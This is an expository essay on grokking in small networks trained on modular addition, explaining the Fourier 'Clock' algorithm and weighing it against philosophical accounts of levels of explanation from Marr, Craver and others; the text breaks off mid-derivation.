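# Grokking on Modular Addition and the Joining of Levels of Explanation

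## Modular addition and delayed generalization

Modular addition is addition that wraps around at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Small neural networks can learn it from examples. They often fit all the training data early on, keep failing on all other sums, and then start to get those right thousands of steps later. Researchers call this grokking, or delayed generalization.

Engineers can usually measure how well a network performs without knowing what computation it carries out. Networks that do modular addition are a well-known exception. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what one such network computes, how that computation developed during training, and why it led to correct answers on new sums. This is close to a full explanation of one small network, which raises the question of what it shows about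 explaining networks in general.

The work on grokking may show that explanations at different levels (the algorithm, the training history, the behaviour) can join into one. Or perhaps a mathematical theory of learning is what joins them, and the algorithm is a detail. Or they may join only because the task is tiny and regular. Neel Nanda is fairly cautious. In a self-review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the forum post from which the paper grew, he counts the work mainly as proof that a trained network can be reverse engineered at all. He adds that the model was small and the task clean, that he and his co-authors did not understand some details of even this model, and that people often overrate the result.

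### Addition on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers a and b, dividing by a fixed number P, and keeping the remainder. This is written a + b mod P. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. The sum is 13, and dividing by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. With P = 113, the sum of 100 and 50 is 150, and the answer is 37.

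Inputs and answers both run from 0 to P − 1, so with P = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. That is few enough to list, which is much of the task's appeal. Pearce and colleagues call the task "essentially the fruit fly of grokking", meaning that researchers can train such networks by the thousand and inspect every weight. Huang and Li (2025) still introduce it as a standard testbed in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*.

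### What training involves

A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable values, called weights. Researchers randomly split the possible sums into a training set and a test set. They use the training set to adjust the weights, and the test set only to check whether the network has learned something general.

Each number enters as a one-hot vector: a list of P entries, all 0 except for a single 1 in the place that belongs to that number. Multiplying such a list by a matrix of weights just picks out one column of the matrix. The first layer is therefore a lookup table, with one column per number and whatever contents training happens to put there. At the other end the network produces P scores, one for each possible answer. These scores are the logits, and the answer with the highest logit is the network's answer. (Huang and Li make the rule strict and count a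 tie at the top as an error.)

Accuracy is the share of sums the network gets right, but training uses a finer measure, the loss. The network's logits are converted to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss on a sum is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. With 113 possible answers, the loss is ln 113, about 4.73, if the network spreads its probability evenly, and it falls toward 0 as the probability of the correct answer nears 1. The loss can keep falling long after accuracy has reached 100 percent, because the gap between the correct logit and the others can always grow. At each step, the training program calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss on the training set, and moves the weight a little that way.

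Weight decay also shrinks each weight slightly towards zero at every training step. This counteracts the pressure towards more extreme logits, which generally need larger weights. Training therefore favours a solution that reaches a low loss with small weights over one that needs large weights to reach the same loss.

### Why nearby sums do not help

In many tasks a network can do well by treating similar inputs alike, since a photograph that closely resembles a known cat is probably a cat. That doesn't work here because any two different one-hot vectors are equally far apart, so 5 is no closer to 6 than to 90. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) write in *Grokking* that the symbols have "no internal structure", and a network can learn about them only from the equations in which they occur. As they point out, adding modulo p − 1 is the same problem as multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime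 p, except that the symbols are renamed, so a network has no information to distinguish the two.

Similar pairs are an even worse guide to the answer. With P = 113, the pairs most similar to 20 + 30 share one of its two numbers, such as 20 + 31 or 64 + 30. Changing one number always changes the sum, so a rule that copied the answer of the closest training example would be wrong every time. Swapping the numbers does preserve the answer, but if the training set holds 30 percent of all pairs, it contains the swapped version of an unseen pair only about 30 percent of the time.

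Power and colleagues compare the task to a Sudoku, because each answer occurs exactly once in every row and column of the addition table. But with 30 percent of the table filled in, crossing off the answers that already appear in an empty cell's row or column still leaves roughly half of the 113 candidates.

Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) prove the general point in *Why Do You Grok?*. Their theorem covers methods that predict the answer to a new case from a weighted sum over the training cases, using a measure of similarity fixed before any data arrive. If that measure treats the number symbols as interchangeable, the method needs at least a constant fraction of all possible cases to reach a small error. The theorem concerns how this requirement grows with P, so it does not settle whether 30 percent is enough at P = 113. They also prove that suitably constrained networks can generalize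 from a share of the table that shrinks as P grows. The obstacle is therefore the fixed similarity measure, which a network can overcome by changing its internal features during training.

### The discovery of grokking

Power and her colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, studied how small networks fill in missing entries in operation tables. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Each had two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting its embeddings. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, several polynomials, and the composition of permutations of five objects.

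Power and colleagues' best-known curve comes from division, with half of the table as the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little until 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after nearly a million. This is an extreme case. They turned weight decay off and extended the run to a million steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of their other experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps.

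"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" reports that the delay depends heavily on the amount of data. For the permutation task, when the training set held about 25 to 30 percent of the table, removing one percent of the data raised the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent. The time needed to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Weight decay was the most effective intervention tested, more than halving the data needed compared with most others. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks never generalized within the step limit, even with 95 percent of the table in the training set.

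Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that the numbers lay along a circle. They did not work out what computation used the circle.

Other researchers soon found delayed generalization outside modular arithmetic. Mohamadi and colleagues list image classifiers, greatest common divisors and matrix completion among the cases.

### The network with P = 113

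Nanda and colleagues simplified the setting. Their main network is a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113. It takes three symbols as input, a, b and an equals sign, and gives its answer at the position of the equals sign.

| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| Modulus P | 113 |
| Possible pairs | 12,769 |
| Training set | 30 percent of the pairs, about 3,830 |
| Length of each number's internal vector | 128 |
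| Attention heads | 4, each of dimension 32 |
| Hidden units | 512 |
| Training method | AdamW, learning rate 0.001, weight decay 1 |
| Length of training | 40,000 epochs |

The lookup table turns a and b into vectors of 128 values. The attention heads, the only part of the network that moves information between symbols, then carry information from a and b to the equals sign. Each of the 512 hidden units takes a weighted sum of that information and replaces it with zero if it is negative. A last set of weights converts their outputs into 113 logits. These sizes give about 226,000 weights, nearly sixty for every training example, which is more than enough to store the training answers one by one.

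An epoch is one pass through the training set. The program uses the whole set for every update, so an epoch is also a single step. AdamW is a common training method that scales each weight's step by the recent history of its gradients and applies weight decay separately. With these settings, decay removes a thousandth of every weight at each step. Without opposing updates from the loss gradient, a weight would lose half its size in about 700 epochs, so decay has a strong effect over 40,000 epochs.

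Training accuracy soon reaches 100 percent. Test accuracy stays low and test loss stays high for around 10,000 epochs, and then test accuracy climbs to nearly 100 percent. Nanda and colleagues repeated the run from five random starting points and saw the same pattern each time, although the climb came at different times. Because the addition table is finite, they could measure generalization exactly by testing every pair outside the training set, which is rare in machine learning.

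The delay depends on the amount of training data, the weight decay and the modulus. With the same modulus and 60 percent or more of the pairs in the training set, the networks generalized immediately; with 10 or 20 percent, they had not generalized by the end of 40,000 epochs. At P = 53, the networks did not generalize with the standard weight decay, but they grokked when it was five times as strong. At P = 401, with 30 percent of the pairs, there was no delay, whatever the weight decay. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to the larger amount of data, about 48,000 pairs.

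In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, weaker weight decay made grokking slower, and networks trained without weight decay or some substitute did not grok. This seems to conflict with the 2022 division curve, which Power and colleagues obtained without weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that in runs without weight decay, sudden instabilities of the training method can have a similar effect.

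### Waves over the numbers

To read the weights of this network one needs a piece of standard mathematics. Suppose some quantity inside the network, say one row of the lookup table, has a value for each number from 0 to 112. Plotted in order, the 113 values make a curve. Any such curve is a sum of fixed waves, in exactly one way: a constant, plus a cosine wave and a sine wave for each frequency k from 1 to 56. At the number n these waves have the values

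cos(2πkn/113) and sin(2πkn/113).

The frequency k is the number of full cycles the wave makes as n goes from 0 to 113. One constant and 56 pairs of waves make 113 waves for 113 values, so no information is lost or added. Each wave is a Fourier component, and the discrete Fourier transform calculates how much of each one a curve contains. Frequencies above 56 are redundant because, when n is a whole number, the waves for k and 113 − k are the same except for a change of sign in the sine.

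These waves suit the task because they repeat every 113 numbers. A sum above 112 therefore has the same wave values as its remainder, so taking the remainder requires no separate step. A lookup table filled with wave values also gives the numbers a circular order that the one-hot encoding lacks.

The transform is also a test for structure. A table with arbitrary contents would have components of broadly similar size at all frequencies, so a table with a few large components and almost nothing elsewhere is very unlikely to arise by chance. For a quantity that depends on both a and b, as each logit does, each wave is the product of a wave in a and a wave in b, which gives 113 × 113 waves.

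### What there is to explain

People easily confuse what the trained network computes, how it learned to compute it, and why it succeeds on pairs outside the training set.

The first of these concerns the finished network. An answer describes an algorithm and shows where in the weights each step takes place. Nanda and colleagues claim that theirs adds by turning numbers into rotations and composing them, which they call Fourier multiplication. How the network got there is a question about the 40,000 epochs, and an answer has to say what the intermediate networks were doing and what pushed them along. (Their account has phases of memorization, circuit formation and cleanup.)

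The network gets every training example right at both epoch 5,000 and epoch 20,000, so training accuracy alone cannot show which version will add unseen pairs correctly. If the later network does use rotations, that would explain its success on unseen pairs, because the trigonometry holds for every a and b, whether or not the pair was in the training set. But the trigonometry does not explain why training arrives at rotations when a stored list of answers already fits the data, or why this takes 10,000 epochs rather than 500. A theory of training might predict the delay quite well even if it does not include rotations.

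## What joining levels of explanation would require

Someone could correctly explain what the network computes, how it learned to do so, and why it succeeds on new sums, and still have three unrelated explanations. Philosophers of science have long argued about what would join such explanations into one. Much of that argument concerns the brain, because psychologists, physiologists and molecular biologists all study it. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, developed one of the main positions.

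### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed explaining any information-processing system at three levels. The computational level specifies which output the system should give for each input. The algorithmic level describes how the system represents information and what steps it takes from input to output. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a supermarket cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it could represent them in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and with decimals it would add the last digits first and carry when necessary. At the implementation level, gears or a silicon chip could carry out these steps.

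For the network with P = 113, the problem is to compute a + b mod 113. Possible algorithms include a stored list of answers, ordinary addition followed by subtracting 113 when the sum is 113 or more, and the rotations that Nanda and colleagues report. The implementation is how the lookup table, the attention heads and the hidden units carry out the algorithm's steps.

Marr thought that one should usually start with the problem a system solves. To understand how birds fly, he advised starting with aerodynamics rather than feathers. This is easy for modular addition because the researchers chose the problem and can write it in one line, but nobody can state a language model's problem as exactly.

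### Wholes and their working parts

Craver's levels concern parts and wholes. In *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, Povich and Craver (2017) define a part and its activity as being at a lower level than a whole if they contribute to what the whole does. Being inside the whole isn't enough. In *Levels*, Craver (2015) gives the example of a pool player whose arm muscles are working parts of his shot, while his hair is not.

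*No Levels, No Problems* (Eronen, 2013) summarizes the standard example, spatial memory. At the top level, an animal remembers its way around. One part of the mechanism behind that ability is the hippocampus, a brain region that forms a map of the surroundings. The hippocampus works through neurons and the synapses between them, and the synapses work through molecules such as receptors and ions. These four levels apply only to this mechanism. Another may have two or seven, and researchers have to find out how many.

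According to Povich and Craver, Marr's three levels are instead three descriptions of the same whole. An algorithm isn't inside a computation the way a receptor is inside a synapse. Moving down Marr's levels means describing the whole network differently, whereas moving down Craver's levels means looking at smaller pieces of it. Each piece can also have Marr's three descriptions, since an attention head also does something, by some procedure, with some set of weights.

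The two kinds of link need different evidence. Anyone can check mathematically, without seeing a network, that composing rotations gives the right remainder. But the claim that certain hidden units in this network carry out a certain step is empirical, and it could be false even if the mathematics is correct.

### Reduction and the mosaic

In 1958 the philosophers Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam divided the world into six layers: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. Each layer had its own science, and science would become unified as researchers explained each layer by the one below. In the stricter versions of this view, explaining meant deriving the higher theory from the lower one, using laws that connect their vocabularies.

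Anyone with the network's roughly 226,000 weights can calculate its answer to every sum, but deriving a system's behavior isn't enough to explain it. One can often predict what a system will do from correlations alone, as when a doctor predicts the course of a disease from its symptoms without knowing the cause. Povich and Craver still consider derivations a valuable check. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, for instance, recovered the shape of a nerve impulse from measurements of ions and the laws of electrical circuits.

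A complete list of details also doesn't show which ones matter. A nerve impulse triggers the release of chemical transmitters by raising the voltage across the cell membrane, and the exact arrangement of the ions matters only through its effect on that voltage. Something similar may be true of networks. If many different settings of the weights would produce the same rotation, and the answer depends only on the rotation, then the explanation should include the rotation but can omit most details of the weights.

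In *Beyond reduction* (Craver, 2005), Craver proposes mosaic unity as an alternative to reduction. He argues that fields integrate their research by adding constraints on a shared description of a mechanism that spans several levels. Their findings have to fit the same mechanism, but no field has to derive its theory from another's. His example is long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in the strength of a synapse after rapid, repeated stimulation. Many had taken its link to memory as a model case of reduction, but Craver argues that mosaic unity fits the history better.

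*The first two decades of CREB-memory research* (Bickle, 2021) describes findings that give an example of a constraint. Animals given drugs that block protein synthesis could still learn and remember for a short time, but they did not form long-term memories. This rules out any molecular theory in which initial learning depends on new proteins. It also supports the psychologists' distinction between short-term and long-term memory.

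A review of Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds a tension in his position. If mechanisms really produce the effects, the reviewer argues, it is hard to justify stopping at a higher level for convenience. The nerve impulse case partly answers this objection. Voltage is the better thing to cite there mainly because it makes the difference to the outcome, rather than because it is convenient.

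### Changing a part and changing the whole

Craver proposed a test, which he calls mutual manipulability, for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. Researchers change the part and see whether the behaviour of the whole changes. They also set the whole to work and see whether the part changes. If both happen, that is good evidence that the part belongs to the mechanism.

Bickle recounts experiments in both directions on CREB, a protein that helps switch genes on and off. In one direction, experimenters changed a part and observed the whole animal. Mice bred without two forms of CREB learned normally and did well on tests of short-term memory, but did badly on long-term versions of the same tests. In the other direction, Sheena Josselyn and her colleagues had the whole animal remember something and observed its parts. They gave extra CREB to some cells in the amygdala, a region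 involved in fear, and trained the mice to fear a tone. When they tested the animals' memory, the cells with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as other cells to show a chemical trace of recent activity.

In a later experiment, Josselyn's group killed the cells with extra CREB after training, and the fear memory disappeared. Killing a similar number of randomly chosen cells had no effect, so the number of cells lost does not explain the result.

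The same experiments are much easier with a network. A researcher can delete one hidden unit, or one wave from the lookup table, and count the wrong answers. In the other direction, the researcher can give the network a different sum and record how every unit responds. Unlike someone experimenting on a mouse, the researcher always has an exact copy of the network to use as a control.

The test can miss working parts. As Povich and Craver point out, the walls around an engine's pistons don't change while the engine runs, and removing a redundant part may have no effect on the whole. A network with 512 hidden units and one small task may well have redundant units. If deleting a unit has no effect, the unit may be idle, or others may be doing the same job.

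*Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms* (Kistler, 2025) also discusses an objection of principle. On a common theory of causation, testing whether one thing affects another requires changing the first without also changing the second in some other way. But a whole contains its parts, so no one can intervene on the two separately this way. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a post on the Brains blog, replies that scientists carry out these manipulations all the time, so something must be wrong with the objection.

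Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive relevance & mutual manipulability revisited*, concede part of the objection. They keep a refined version of the test, which they call "matched interlevel experiments", as a way of gathering evidence. But they now argue that something is a working part because it lies on the causal path between the start of the mechanism's activity and its end. In a network this path is visible, since it runs from the input numbers through the weights to the logits. So the objection seems to matter more for metaphysics than for studying a network.

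### Training as a cause

A constitutive explanation uses a thing's parts and their organization to explain what it does, while an etiological explanation uses past causes to explain how it came to be as it is. A constitutive explanation of a watch describes its gears, and an etiological one describes the watchmaker's work.

Povich and Craver show how easily parts get confused with causes. Neuroscientists use "long-term potentiation" both for the process of strengthening a synapse and for the strengthened synapse that results. The opening of certain receptors is part of the process, so it doesn't cause the process, but it is one of the causes of the result. "Learning" is ambiguous in the same way in work on grokking, where it can refer to the 40,000 epochs of training or to the ability the network has at the end.

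This makes it difficult to call the explanation of grokking a joining of levels. The training run is part of the network's history, not a working part of the finished network or one of Marr's three descriptions of it. Mutual manipulability also fails, because a different training run may well lead to a different algorithm, but changing the finished network can't change the training it has already had.

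One way around this is to treat a process that extends over time as the whole. Craver mentions a rat that learns a maze over many trials. The rat isn't learning at any single instant, since learning is a kind of change, but the whole series of trials can count as one thing with different parts at different times. Similarly, a training run, during which the network keeps changing, can be a mechanism in its own right, with gradient updates and weight decay among its working parts.

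That still leaves two mechanisms, a training process that produces a network over 40,000 epochs and a trained network that takes two numbers and gives their sum. They are connected because the weights that training ends with are the ones the network uses to compute the sum. An explanation that joins them would therefore have to show how training built the parts of the network that carry out the algorithm, and that the appearance of those parts accounts for the change in test accuracy.

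This is looser than Craver's levels of mechanisms. It is still in the spirit of the mosaic, since facts about how a thing came about can limit what it could now be, and Craver also counts etiological explanations as mechanistic. But people who say that work on grokking joins levels use "level" for at least three relations: between descriptions of one network, between the network and its parts, and between the network and its past.

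### Objections to the mosaic

Levy thinks that the mosaic asks for too little. In *The unity of neuroscience* (2016), he accepts that it avoids the problems of the six-layer picture, but argues that neuroscientists should aim for more than findings that fit together mechanism by mechanism. He proposes a "flat" view, in which unity comes from patterns of explanation that recur across many phenomena. His examples include canonical neural computations, which are standard operations that the brain may use in many places. (He distinguishes this from the philosopher Philip Kitcher's better-known account of explanation as unification.)

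If Levy is right, even a perfect explanation of one network might unify very little. Researchers would also need to find the same algorithm, or the same course of training, in other networks. Those who hope for a general mathematical theory of learning want something closer to Levy's ideal than to Craver's. The two ideals are compatible, but a case can meet one without meeting the other.

Other critics think the mosaic view makes explanations fit together too neatly. They contrast two models that use the same metaphors. In the late 1970s neuroscientists drew the gate of the sodium channel, a pore in the nerve cell's membrane, as a vague blob. Over the following decades they replaced it with a detailed account of the moving protein. Psychologists also spoke of a filter, which selects the information that gets a person's attention, but they improved their models for decades without filling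 in the neural parts. Some psychological models of memory even conflict with current neural ones, and researchers keep both because they explain different things. On this view, explanations in different fields overlap like patches on a garment, and a mismatch isn't always a reason to reject one.

I find a mismatch between levels harder to accept for the network than for the brain. Psychologists can attribute one to how little anyone knows about the neurons, but every weight in the network can be inspected. If a proposed algorithm doesn't fit some of the weights, researchers can measure how much the network's performance depends on them. A poor fit would then count against the algorithm, or at least against the claim that it is a complete explanation.

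Bickle defends what he calls ruthless reductionism. He points out that the scientists who linked CREB to memory changed a molecule, observed the animal's behaviour, and said they had found a molecular mechanism of memory. They often measured effects on cells too, but these effects were not their goal. Bickle argues that the intermediate levels are unnecessary for explaining the behaviour in these experiments. He doesn't deny that neurons and circuits exist, or that they help explain other things.

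Similarly, a researcher studying grokking can strengthen the weight decay, see that the network generalizes sooner, and leave the algorithm out of the explanation. Bickle quotes a reply from William Bechtel, another philosopher of neuroscience, that people who skip the intermediate levels tend to give too much credit to the one factor they have changed. Bechtel compares them to geneticists who claimed to have explained a trait once they had found a gene for it, although many other genes and the environment also played a part. The warning seems right, but it doesn't show that the intermediate level is always needed. That depends on whether knowing the algorithm improves predictions about the delay.

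Bickle also doubts that much integration has taken place in neuroscience. Researchers who study molecules and those who study cognition often work on different campuses, apply to different funders and publish in different sections of the same journal. Research on grokking has few of these obstacles, since a handful of people can study the behaviour, the algorithm and the training of the same network in one paper. But the evidence for all three may then rest on the same assumptions.

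Eronen would drop the notion of levels. His main complaint is that Craver has no workable rule for when two things are at the same level. The eye's rod and cone cells contain the same type of ion channel, doing the same job. Yet on Craver's account, a channel in a rod is in no sense at the same level as one in a cone, because they are parts of different parts. The account does, however, put single sodium ions at the same level as a whole segment of a rod cell, which is at least ten million times larger. Eronen thinks it is enough to say what is part of what, and at which scale of size or time things happen.

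Povich and Craver largely concede the point about sameness. They say that being at the same level has no deep significance, and that what matters is whether one thing is a working part of another. Craver still defends the word "level" in *Defending Levels*, a 2022 conference talk, where he calls the wish to abolish levels an overreaction to the real problem that people confuse different kinds of level. His solution is to ask each time what is being sorted into levels and what puts one item above another. By this standard, Marr's levels and levels of organization are both useful as long as nobody draws conclusions about one from the other.

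Craver returned to the subject in 2025 with "Defending levels by trading waves for trees". The title refers to two pictures of levels by the philosopher William Wimsatt. In one, levels are like waves, with peaks of regularity at certain sizes throughout nature. In the other, levels branch like a tree because different kinds of wholes have different kinds of parts. *Levels* had already favoured the branching picture.

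This dispute matters little for grokking. No experiment depends on whether an attention head is at the same level as a hidden unit. The claim that explanations have been joined can be restated in Eronen's terms, as a claim about how findings about the parts, the whole and the past of one network bear on each other.

### Levels applied to neural networks

He et al. recommend Marr's scheme to people who study artificial networks. They argue that each level contributes something the others can't, and that findings at one level narrow the search at the others. For example, knowing the problem rules out some algorithms, and so does knowing what the parts can do. If findings at different levels conflict, something needs further investigation.

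Their worked example is deception by AI systems. At the computational level, researchers would have to say what counts as lying for such a system. At the algorithmic level, they would ask how the system represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and at the implementation level, which parts of the network are involved. They observe that most earlier research had concentrated on implementation and left the computational level relatively unexplored. Modular addition doesn't have this problem, because its computational level is a formula.

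Marr's scheme has no obvious place for training. He et al. mention research that studies networks through their development, and they cite the biologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions about animal behaviour, one of which is how a behaviour develops during an individual's life. But they organize their methods by Marr's three levels.

*Explanation in an Emerging Science of Large Language Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a broader scheme that sorts explanations along four axes: level of organization, mode of analysis, temporal scope and scope of generalization. Grokking is one of its two cases. The other is in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Making time a separate axis seems right to me, because it avoids treating the training run as one more level. Scope of generalization matters too, because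 explaining one network is different from explaining all networks trained on a task. A classification like this helps people see which explanations they have, but two explanations can both fit into it without supporting each other.

### Three tests

The literature suggests three tests of whether explanations are really joined.

Joining levels requires, first, that findings at one level exclude serious options at another. This requirement comes from Craver's idea of mutual constraint. The P = 113 network, for example, has a single layer of attention, so information can move between the symbols only once. That excludes any algorithm that passes intermediate results back and forth between them. Training and algorithm should constrain each other in the same way. If weight decay pushes the network from a stored list to a general method, the general method must be able to reach a low loss with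 smaller weights than the list. If it can't, the account of either the algorithm or the training is wrong.

The second test, adapted from mutual manipulability, is whether interventions at one level have predicted effects at another. Someone who claims that the network adds using certain waves should be able to predict how removing them will change its answers, and removing other waves of similar size should do much less harm. For the link with training, predictions can only run forward in time. Researchers can change the weight decay and check which parts form, or alter a network halfway through training and check whether it then generalizes earlier or later. Predicting when the parts will form is a stronger test than observing that changing the training changes the outcome, since almost any theory would predict that.

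The third test is whether the evidence at each level is independent. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Craver wants explanations "that can withstand scrutiny from independent perspectives and with independent techniques". Neuroscientists get some independence by using different instruments. In a network, all the evidence comes from the same weights, often through the same mathematical transform, so two results can be independent only in the sense that neither was used to produce the other. If researchers find certain waves in the finished network and then measure how strong those waves were at each stage of training, the measurements are bound to end with strong waves, so that alone would be weak support. It would be better evidence if the waves began to grow before test accuracy rose, or if their growth matched a quantity calculated without knowing about the waves, such as the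 total size of the weights.

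## The algorithm found in the trained network

The network composes the rotations for a and b, then compares the result with the rotation for each possible answer. Nanda and colleagues call this algorithm Fourier multiplication, and other researchers call it the Clock.

### Adding by rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed at evenly spaced positions around a wheel. Turning the wheel by 100 positions and then by another 50 has the same result as turning it by 37, which is 100 + 50 mod 113. At frequency k, each step is k times as long, so the number n corresponds to the angle wn, where w = 2πk/P and P = 113. Because 113 is prime, every number still has its own position, but the numbers are in a different order around the wheel.

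The lookup table stores each number's position as two coordinates, cos(wn) and sin(wn). It does this for a handful of frequencies at once.

The network then needs the coordinates of the position after both turns. Two standard identities give them:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Applying the identities is the hard step for a neural network, because they multiply a term that depends on a by one that depends on b, while a layer of weights can only multiply its inputs by constants and add the results. The network can multiply the two terms only in its attention heads or its hidden units.

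Finally, the network compares the combined rotation with each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This step is easy, because each output belongs to one fixed c. The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are therefore constants, and the last set of weights can store them. The result is 1 if c is the correct answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does the same at every frequency it uses and adds up the results, each with its own strength α:

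logit(c) = sum over k of αₖ cos(wₖ(a+b−c))

### Three plus six, modulo seven

A small case shows the whole calculation. With P = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the sum is 9 and the correct answer is 2. At frequency 1 each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees. The number 3 then has the cosine −0.90 and the sine 0.43, and the number 6 has the cosine 0.62 and the sine −0.78. The identities give

cos(w(a+b)) = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

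sin(w(a+b)) = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

which are the coordinates of the number 2. To score the candidate c = 1, the network combines these with the coordinates of 1, which are 0.62 and 0.78, and gets (−0.22)(0.62) + (0.97)(0.78) = 0.62. The other candidates work the same way.

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
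| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both added | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone gives the correct answer the highest logit, but the logits of the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, are close. The margin between the correct logit and the highest wrong one is only 0.38. Adding frequency 2 raises the margin to 1.60. Doubling the strength of frequency 1 instead would raise it only to 0.75.

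### Why several frequencies help

The correct answer scores 1 at every frequency, but which wrong answers score high depends on the frequency. In the example, the wrong answers 1 and 3 score high at frequency 1 and low at frequency 2, while 5 and 6 do the reverse. Only the correct answer scores high at every frequency, so it has the highest total when the network adds the scores.

When P = 7, there are only three frequencies, and using all of them gives every wrong answer a score of exactly −0.5 and the correct answer a score of 3. For any prime, summing over all the frequencies gives the correct answer the highest score and all the wrong answers the same score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, gives the general formula and adds that a network need not follow it literally.

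The problem with a single frequency is much worse at P = 113, where neighbouring positions on the wheel are so close together that the margin is only about 0.0015. In an example with frequency 14 from Nanda and colleagues, a wrong answer 8 away from the correct one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer 16 away scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but below zero at frequency 52. If the network's five frequencies had equal strength, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.59, a margin of 2.41.

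A network can also widen a small margin by making all its logits larger, but weight decay makes that costly. To reach the trained network's test loss with one frequency, it would have to multiply the cosine by more than 10,000. With five equal frequencies, a factor of about seven would be enough. (A theory based on the largest possible margin starts from a similar idea.)

The choice of frequencies seems to depend mostly on the random initial weights. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way, and each used a different combination of three or four frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. This makes sense, because any single frequency is as good as any other when P is prime.

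### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues noticed that nearly everything in the trained network was periodic, and worked out the algorithm from that pattern.

The Fourier transform of the lookup table had sizeable components at only six of the 56 frequencies. Later parts of the network appeared to use five of these, called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and hidden units also varied periodically with a and b. As a function of both inputs, the logits could contain 12,769 product waves, but only twenty were of significant size, namely the four products of sines and cosines at each key frequency.

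This pattern doesn't show what the network does with the waves. The lookup table, for example, clearly contains a sixth frequency that the network seems not to use. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this problem to throwing the block letters of a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might recover the word from the ripples, but that wouldn't show that the pond represents it.

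### Reading out the answer

The last two sets of weights have no nonlinear step between them, so they act as one matrix with 113 rows, one for each answer, and 512 columns, one for each hidden unit. Describing a matrix of this shape can take up to 113 independent patterns, but Nanda and colleagues found that ten were nearly enough for this one, so its rank is approximately 10. The ten patterns are a cosine and a sine over the possible answers at each of the five key frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 percent of the matrix, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries.

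Each of the ten patterns comes with its own weighted sum of the 512 hidden units. If the network uses rotations, the sum that feeds cos(wc) should be a multiple of cos(w(a+b)), and the one that feeds sin(wc) should be a multiple of sin(w(a+b)). For the cosine at frequency 14, the two largest terms were

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

where the identity requires equal coefficients with opposite signs. Across the ten sums, a single multiple of cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)) accounted for between 93.2 and 98.2 percent of the variance, meaning the variation over all pairs of inputs.

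I think this is the most informative of the measurements that leave the network unchanged. Researchers often look for information inside a network by training a separate program to detect it, but that program may pick up information the network doesn't use. Here the directions come from the network's own output weights, so whatever lies along them reaches the logits.

The formula also fits the logits well. The network produces 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, or about 1.44 million in total. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)), with only five adjustable coefficients, explained 95 percent of their variance.

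That figure isn't enough to determine which algorithm produced the logits. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied a network with fixed attention that mainly uses a different algorithm, the Pizza. The Clock formula nevertheless explained 98 percent of the variance in the network's logits, compared with 86 percent for the Pizza formula. They traced the Clock's better fit to weaker waves at twice the main frequencies, which compensate for a shortcoming of the Pizza algorithm.

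### Attention heads and hidden units

Nanda and colleagues also looked for the place where the products come from. An attention head at the equals sign decides how much weight to give to a and how much to b, then takes a weighted average of information from the two. In this network, the weight on a was close to

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))

plus a similar term in sines, with one frequency for each head. This form accounted for 98 to 99 percent of the variation in every head.

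It matters because the head multiplies this weight by the information it carries. Suppose that information includes cos(wa) from the first number and cos(wb) from the second. The weighted average then contains α(cos(wa) − cos(wb))², which expands to

α(cos²(wa) − 2cos(wa)cos(wb) + cos²(wb))

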